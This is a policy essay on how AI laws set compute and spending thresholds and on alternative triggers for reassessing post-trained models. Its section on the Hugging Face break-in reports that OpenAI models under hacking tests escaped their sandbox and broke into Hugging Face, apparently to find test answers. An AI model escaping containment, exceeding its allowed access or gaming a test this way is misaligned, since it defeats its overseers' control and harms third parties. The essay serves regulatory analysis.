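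Nesov's own estimates show how little outsiders knew. He had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and now thinks that several of them took less than a third of that. Anthropic had given an earlier clue in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced in March 2025. It said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger.

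At the price implied by SB 1047, $30 million would have bought about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a comparable model would have used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP by early 2026, just over the threshold, but most Claude models stayed below it. The estimate is rough because the price is vague, but it fits McCandlish's account that progress relied less on extra compute than people expected.

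The law had been in force for 11 months before the public learned any of this. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret from competitors, and McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing it would have some downside for Anthropic.

### The proposal to lower the threshold

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10^26 FLOP threshold a starting point. Since June 2026, it has proposed covering large developers' models starting at 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

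*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes an open statement, signed by Steven Pinker and Dan Hendrycks among others, that accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The accusation is general and doesn't mention the 10^25 proposal. If McCandlish is right about who would be affected, that proposal is a poor example of self-serving regulation. He expects the change to bring in more of Anthropic's models than of most other developers', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. A rival that needs more compute for the same result probably has more models above 10^26 already. But McCandlish accepts that Anthropic cannot see its rivals' figures, so nobody outside those companies can check the comparison. The proposal would also put little burden on start-ups, because it applies only to large developers.

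A lower threshold could cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed a fixed threshold such as the EU's by the end of 2028. Many will be far from the frontier by then. Limiting the rule to large developers would reduce the number, but large developers can also release many minor models.

The lower threshold would still miss some strong models, probably including Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. It would also soon become outdated if algorithms keep improving quickly. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year, that progress would offset a tenfold reduction in the threshold in about two years.

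### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models exploited an unknown flaw to get out of their isolated test environment. They then broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

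*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. KQED attributes this to the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which requires death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. IT之家 paraphrases McCandlish as instead blaming reliance on the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

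KQED's explanation is more convincing, because the harm requirement alone excluded the incident. No one has reported a death, an injury or anything close to catastrophic damage. OpenAI would therefore not have had to report the incident even if every model involved had used 10^27 FLOP, or if the threshold had been lowered to 10^25. The compute threshold may also have excluded it, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute these models took, and McCandlish has no access to that information.

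The public would also have learned little from a report. A developer has 15 days to notify California's Office of Emergency Services, and the Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public-records law.

The hack changed the politics. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The hack is a good argument for a broader definition of an incident, but it is weak evidence about any compute threshold, including one for post-training.

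### How a number ages

A fixed compute threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. It becomes too broad as budgets grow. At the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler reported, a developer whose largest model used a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about 20 months. Falling compute prices help make this growth possible, but LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that developers have increased their use of compute faster than prices have fallen, so training costs have still risen dramatically.

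Better algorithms make the threshold too narrow because they let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Nesov guesses that new pre-training methods introduced in 2026 were equivalent to about three times as much compute. If so, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 FLOP would now take about 10^26. The original model would be clearly above the threshold, but another company could now build an equally capable one right at its edge. McCandlish expects this progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

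The operations that thresholds count are also changing. Chips can do more operations per second if each one uses less precise numbers. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic has usually doubled the speed, but Nesov puts the gain at 4.4 times on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. If a law counts every operation equally, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, a developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic can reach the threshold for much less money. The resulting model won't necessarily be better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

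A dollar threshold avoids some of these problems but has its own. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) priced training on Nvidia's H100 chip at $2 an hour, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. Each chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 FLOP costs about $69 million. The $10 million in SB 1047's fine-tuning test would have bought:

$10 million ÷ $2 × 2.88 × 10^18 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

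Suppose that the price of each operation then falls by 30% a year. After three years it is 0.7³, or about 34%, of the starting price, and the same $10 million buys:

1.44 × 10^25 ÷ 0.343 ≈ 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP

A firm could therefore do almost three times as much fine-tuning before it reached the dollar limit. Initially, $10 million would have bought well under the bill's separate compute figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but after three years the firm would pass that figure before reaching the dollar limit. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. After three years, $10 million would buy about 2 × 10^25 FLOP with a 10% annual fall and more than 10^26 with a 50% fall. The bill's inflation adjustment would have loosened the test a little further, raising the limit to about $10.9 million with 3% annual inflation.

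These figures assume the chips are kept busy, which is unrealistic for RL. At 20% of a 16-bit peak of 10^15 operations per second, the assumption used earlier for Xiaomi, $10 million buys only about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the 2024 price. That is a quarter of the first figure, so how a developer trains can change the compute available under a dollar threshold more than three years of prices falling 30% a year.

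### Who can change the number

The European Commission can change the EU's 10^25 threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act lets it do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. The whole process, including drafting, could fit within a year. The Commission can act faster on a single model by using its power to designate models below the threshold.

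California dropped a similar power while drafting SB 53. An earlier version let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation so that the law would keep up with technology, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed that power, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold, according to a later analysis by the committee.

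SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. On the same timetable, a threshold that legislators revised in 2027 would apply from January 2028. SB 1047 would have been quicker to update, because it allowed the state's Government Operations Agency to reset the compute figures from 2027.

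That same agency produced the state's review of its AI safety laws, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November 2026. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), gives three main recommendations, and none of them is a new compute threshold:

- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
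- Companies should report more kinds of safety incident and be able to shut down their models, and the state should be able to order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Standards that literally applied to "all AI companies" would make the 10^26 threshold much less important, because a developer could no longer avoid them by training efficiently. Testing at every stage would also cover post-training without anyone having to measure its cost. Legislators would still have to decide which models need the most expensive tests, and might well keep a compute threshold for that.

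*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes which companies the rules should cover as one of the choices that will shape California's approach for years. Hashim and colleagues report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement the review. A new threshold in California would not automatically change the laws in New York and Illinois, which copied California's definition. Unless their legislators made the same change, developers would face different thresholds across the three states.

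### What the disclosures leave open about post-training

If total compute has become a less reliable marker of capability, a regulator might look more closely at what happens after pre-training. In February 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argued that nearly every major AI regulation relied on the outdated assumption that larger pre-training runs were the main source of new capability.

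Figures that Anthropic published on the same day as McCandlish's statement support part of that argument. Kaplan wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) in response to an OpenAI proposal to set common limits on AI development using pre-training loss, a model's error when predicting text. He objects that the RL stage does not affect this measure at all. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

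These comparisons are good evidence that later training can matter a great deal, but not about spending, because OpenAI has not published what the later training of o1 or o3 cost. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pre-training alone could push companies towards RL, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic, which has thousands of RL environments, has some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A developer may spend as much on a flawed environment as on a sound one, so a spending total would not reveal the flaws.

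Pre-training still matters too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 base models, tested on held-out data from the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Improvement on code may not carry over fully to other text, and the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from extra compute. Still, a legislator who decided in 2025 that progress now came mainly from post-training, and set a threshold only for post-training, could have missed a sharp improvement in base models the following year.

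McCandlish gave only totals, so his disclosure doesn't show which stage a regulator should watch. The algorithms he credits could have improved pre-training, RL or both. His statement would be true of a model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP whether post-training used 5% of that or 40%. SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold would have covered only the 40% case, at 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and only if the bill had not also required the base model to be above 10^26. To find out whether a separate post-training threshold would have worked better, regulators would need the compute for each stage of several models, and test scores from before and after each stage. Xiaomi published something close to that for RL, but Anthropic and OpenAI have not.

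## Tests, elapsed time and company-wide spending as alternative triggers

Until developers publish compute and test scores for each stage of training, regulators have little basis for setting a post-training threshold. But they could require a new assessment when a model's test results change or when enough time has passed since its last assessment. They could also regulate every large developer, whatever its individual models cost, or let officials choose models case by case.

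### Testing the changed model

The most direct alternative to measuring a developer's spending is to test what the model can now do. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for providers to comply with the AI Act, takes this approach to models with systemic risk. Throughout a model's life, the provider runs light tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies. The code suggests basing these points on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or the model's "affordances", such as the tools it can use. Depending on the results, the provider then tests more deeply or carries out a full risk assessment.

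Providers must also complete a full assessment before releasing a model, and again whenever they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for its safety no longer holds. One example in the code is a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the changed model. Providers must update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a better one will replace it within a month, or it counts as "similarly safe or safer".

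The rule on material changes covers cheap improvements that every spending threshold would miss. Xiaomi's Flash model gained 17 points on a software test from $0.9 million of reinforcement learning, and a provider could hardly call that gain immaterial. But the rule sets no minimum benchmark gain, so the provider initially decides whether a smaller one counts.

Thorough testing can cost as much as the improvement being tested. Running AISI's 71 hacking challenges ten times each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, would use up to 35.5 billion tokens. At an assumed $5 per million, that would cost about $178,000, nearly as much as the RL run that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The code limits this burden by letting providers reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

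Tests can also miss some of a model's abilities. Anthropic (2026), in a log of changes to its safety policy, admits that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company thought there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one of its employees wrote that the tests had significantly underestimated the models, but that the models were far enough from the danger thresholds that this probably didn't matter. That distance shrinks as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and said that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

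*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, raises two further objections to using dangerous capabilities as a legal trigger. Such capabilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and a developer that would face new duties after finding them has a reason not to look for them. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic made a similar argument about its own earlier policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have required expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

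The EU code reduces the first problem by requiring tests during development, and the second by requiring assessment after any material change, dangerous or not. The code still relies on the provider's honesty. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that there was no outside standard to prevent this.

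Capability tests alone would also miss the $10 fine-tuning that made GPT-4o behave maliciously. The EU's Joint Research Centre has proposed a dual trigger that adds safety benchmarks to capability tests. This could catch such a change, but the Centre says the available safety benchmarks are still in development.

### Fourfold effective compute or six months

Anthropic once had a more precise rule. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one. Either of two conditions was enough:

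- The model did better on automated tests in risky subjects by the equivalent of a fourfold or greater increase in "effective compute".
- "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated, including better prompting and scaffolding.

The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment at any time.

Effective compute combines the amount of training with the quality of the algorithms. If a developer doubles its training compute and finds a method that makes each operation twice as useful, effective compute rises fourfold. The measure resembles the compute-equivalent gain, but Anthropic planned to track it during pre-training. Anthropic used calendar time for later improvements, explaining that it did not yet have a more precise way to estimate their effect. It presumably knew what it spent on post-training but did not use that figure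 as the trigger.

A trigger based on elapsed time is easy to check and hard to manipulate. A developer can relabel RL as mid-training or move it to another company's chips, but neither delays a six-month deadline. The trigger also covers improvements in scaffolding, which use no training compute.

A trigger based on elapsed time can allow a lot of post-training between assessments. The RL run for Xiaomi's larger model seems to have taken only about a week, so a developer could complete many such runs before a six-month assessment fell due. Anthropic originally tested more often, every three months, but found that this pushed its teams to prioritize frequency over quality. It finished one round three days late, partly to improve its elicitation, and then extended the interval to six months.

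Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under version 3.4 (July 2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of judging that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

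According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic made the rewrite mainly because it did not want to bind itself to costly safeguards that its competitors could ignore. That explains why it dropped its implied promise to pause, but not why it dropped the fourfold rule. An earlier change, in 2024, may be more relevant. Anthropic replaced some specific testing requirements, including a sixfold safety buffer, because new research could make them outdated and evaluation science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

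The AI Futures Project has suggested a different use of elapsed time, in which companies could use a model to automate AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Post-training makes it hard to define when training finished. If every RL run restarts the clock, a company that updates its models monthly could never use the latest version, whereas if no run does, it could use a greatly improved model immediately. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026), a sceptical commentary on such ideas, objects to a related proposal for three to nine months of public use before internal use, because ordinary customers may not expose the risks of giving a model access to a laboratory's training systems. Lorica considers a short delay to complete safety tests more reasonable.

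### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would set a threshold for developers rather than for individual models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they say a legislature could count only compute spending. Either version would measure investment in AI more directly than the revenue tests in state law.

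A trigger based on total spending avoids most of the accounting problems of a post-training threshold, because failed runs, bought data and RL tasks all count and nobody has to assign them to a particular model or stage. Small errors also matter less. A 6% audit error is far too large to check a $10 million threshold, but it would still leave OpenAI's 2024 research compute well above $1 billion. But the definition of research could cause disputes, because it depends partly on whether the work has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broadly capable models.

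The law also wouldn't have to define a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered developers regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found, and how they looked for them. Between reports, a developer would also disclose any decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm, whether it involved a new model, more training for an old one or new software around it. The rules could also cover dangers not tied to any one model, such as the theft of an important algorithm.

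Spending would determine which companies the law covers, but when they had to disclose a change would still depend on a judgement about capability or risk. The proposal therefore replaces a threshold like California's 10^26 FLOP more completely than it replaces a rule on re-testing.

One objection is that a developer could split its spending between several companies to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that an attempt would be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier. Their answer is convincing for the largest developers.

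The proposal is much weaker against smaller firms that build on strong open models. Even renting the 10,500 chips that Reflection AI used for Beam's RL for a full year would cost about $184 million at $2 per chip per hour, less than a fifth of the proposed trigger. A firm that downloads a leading open model and spends $1 million improving it would fall even further below the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to how the law should treat such models. They think company-level rules would still be necessary for the leading developers, and recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

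They also describe a hybrid in which the law would cover all of a company's risky activities once it trained one model with more than 10^26 FLOP or more than $100 million of compute. That would cover more of a leading developer's work, including cheap updates to its smaller models, than a rule limited to the model that crossed the threshold. It still wouldn't cover a small firm that modifies someone else's model.

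### Letting the government choose

The United States has tried selecting models without a published numerical threshold. The June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result licensing in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

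The best argument for this approach is that officials can respond to what they learn about a model, including from classified intelligence. They could select a dangerous model that took little compute to train and ignore an expensive one that posed no new risk. Developers also couldn't stop training just below a threshold they didn't know.

Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't judge how well the system works. A developer may not know whether a large RL update to a released model needs another review, and the public can't tell whether officials treat competitors equally. Officials also have little reason to explain a mistake when the rule is secret. They would need considerable technical expertise, and Lorica expects agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems.

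Two proposals would make selection more predictable. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and to update the definition as models change. The other proposal, which the executive branch was considering, is a self-regulatory organisation. According to a separate Lawfare article, its rules would bind all frontier developers, who could appeal first to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Even with appeals, the organisation would need a way to decide who is a frontier developer and when a changed model needs another test.

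### A low floor with retesting

Combining triggers could avoid some of these weaknesses. Like Heim and Koessler, *Beyond Training* concludes that compute thresholds are useful for initial screening but can't be the whole system. They can also exempt small developers automatically, according to CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*. A legislature could therefore set a low compute floor for the base model and require new tests after any substantial change to a model above that floor.

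The floor could be low because crossing it would only bring light tests. A floor of 10^24 FLOP would cover both of Xiaomi's models and Beam, whose pre-training falls below the EU's 10^25. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU code warned that even 10^25 might soon cover far too many models. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face the full duties, and they asked the Commission to explore thresholds based on capability. A low floor would be compatible with that request if test results, not the floor, determined which providers had the expensive duties.

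The floor should apply to the base model's compute even when another firm modifies the model. The original developer would only have to disclose whether the model was above the floor, which reveals less than an exact figure. But the rule couldn't sensibly cover every modification. Even at $1,000 each, testing the 80,000 modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face would have cost $80 million. A legislature would probably have to limit the duty to firms that offer modified models commercially or to large numbers of users.

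It would also have to decide how large a gain in a light test should lead to a full assessment. Suppose a model answers about 70% of 500 questions correctly. If the two versions' results are independent, chance alone can produce a difference of nearly 6 points between equally good versions:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.057

A margin of 2 points on such a test would cause many false alarms. With 2,000 questions, the difference due to chance falls to about 3 points. The regulator should compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment. Otherwise, a developer could make ten small updates that each stay within the margin but together exceed it. Since even a good test can miss an ability, the rule should also require a full assessment after a fixed period, such as six months.

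This design could also require developers to report the cost and compute of each post-training stage, but no amount would trigger further duties by itself. Developers would then have less reason to relabel work or cut safety training to stay under a limit. If a company said that a $20 million RL run had made no material difference, the regulator could ask why the company had spent the money. Over time, the reports would give legislators the evidence they now lack about how spending relates to test scores.

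This would suit the approach that Singer and colleagues attribute to SB 53, which is to collect evidence from developers and verify it before deciding on further rules. The regulator would have to keep commercially sensitive figures confidential. It would also have to audit some figures, because developers can easily be careless with a report that has no consequences. A legislature could penalise false reports without penalising high spending.

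### Three updates under each rule

Suppose a developer has a model whose base took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, completed a full assessment of it two months ago, and is now considering three separate updates. The first is $1 million of RL that makes the model much better at long coding tasks. The second is $20 million of training that only makes it refuse harmful requests more reliably. The third is new scaffolding that lets it work on hacking tasks for much longer, with no training.

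| Trigger | Cheap RL upgrade | Costly safety update | New scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million of post-training | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| EU code | Caught before release if the provider considers it material | Perhaps at the next six-month update | Caught before release if the provider considers it material |
| Anthropic's 2025 rule | Caught up to four months later | Caught up to four months later | Caught up to four months later |
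| $1 billion of company-wide research | Caught only at large companies | Covered by regular reports at large companies | Caught only at large companies |
| US government selection in 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Compute floor with retesting | Caught | Light test only, unless it finds a problem | Caught if the rule covers scaffolding |
| Spending reports without duties | Recorded, not tested | Recorded, not tested | Mostly invisible |

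The $10 million trigger applies only to the update meant to make the model safer. That update is still worth testing, but a regulator relying on the trigger would miss the two updates that make the model more capable, which should be tested first.

The EU code and the compute floor do best, though both depend on someone noticing the change. The change is easiest to notice when the developer supplies the scaffolding. If a customer builds it, the developer may learn of it only by monitoring how people use the model. The EU code lists material changes in use as grounds for reassessment, but a provider of downloadable weights may have no way to see them.

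The results also change if a small outside firm makes the cheap RL upgrade to an open model. The firm's $1 million of compute would be far below the EU's one-third share, so the firm would not become the provider and the code would not apply to it. The company-wide trigger would not cover it either. A compute floor attached to the base model would cover the firm if it offered the result to the public, but no rule in the table would cover someone who made the same change privately. The most useful assessment of an open model is therefore the one before release, and it should include fine-tuning that an attacker could afford.
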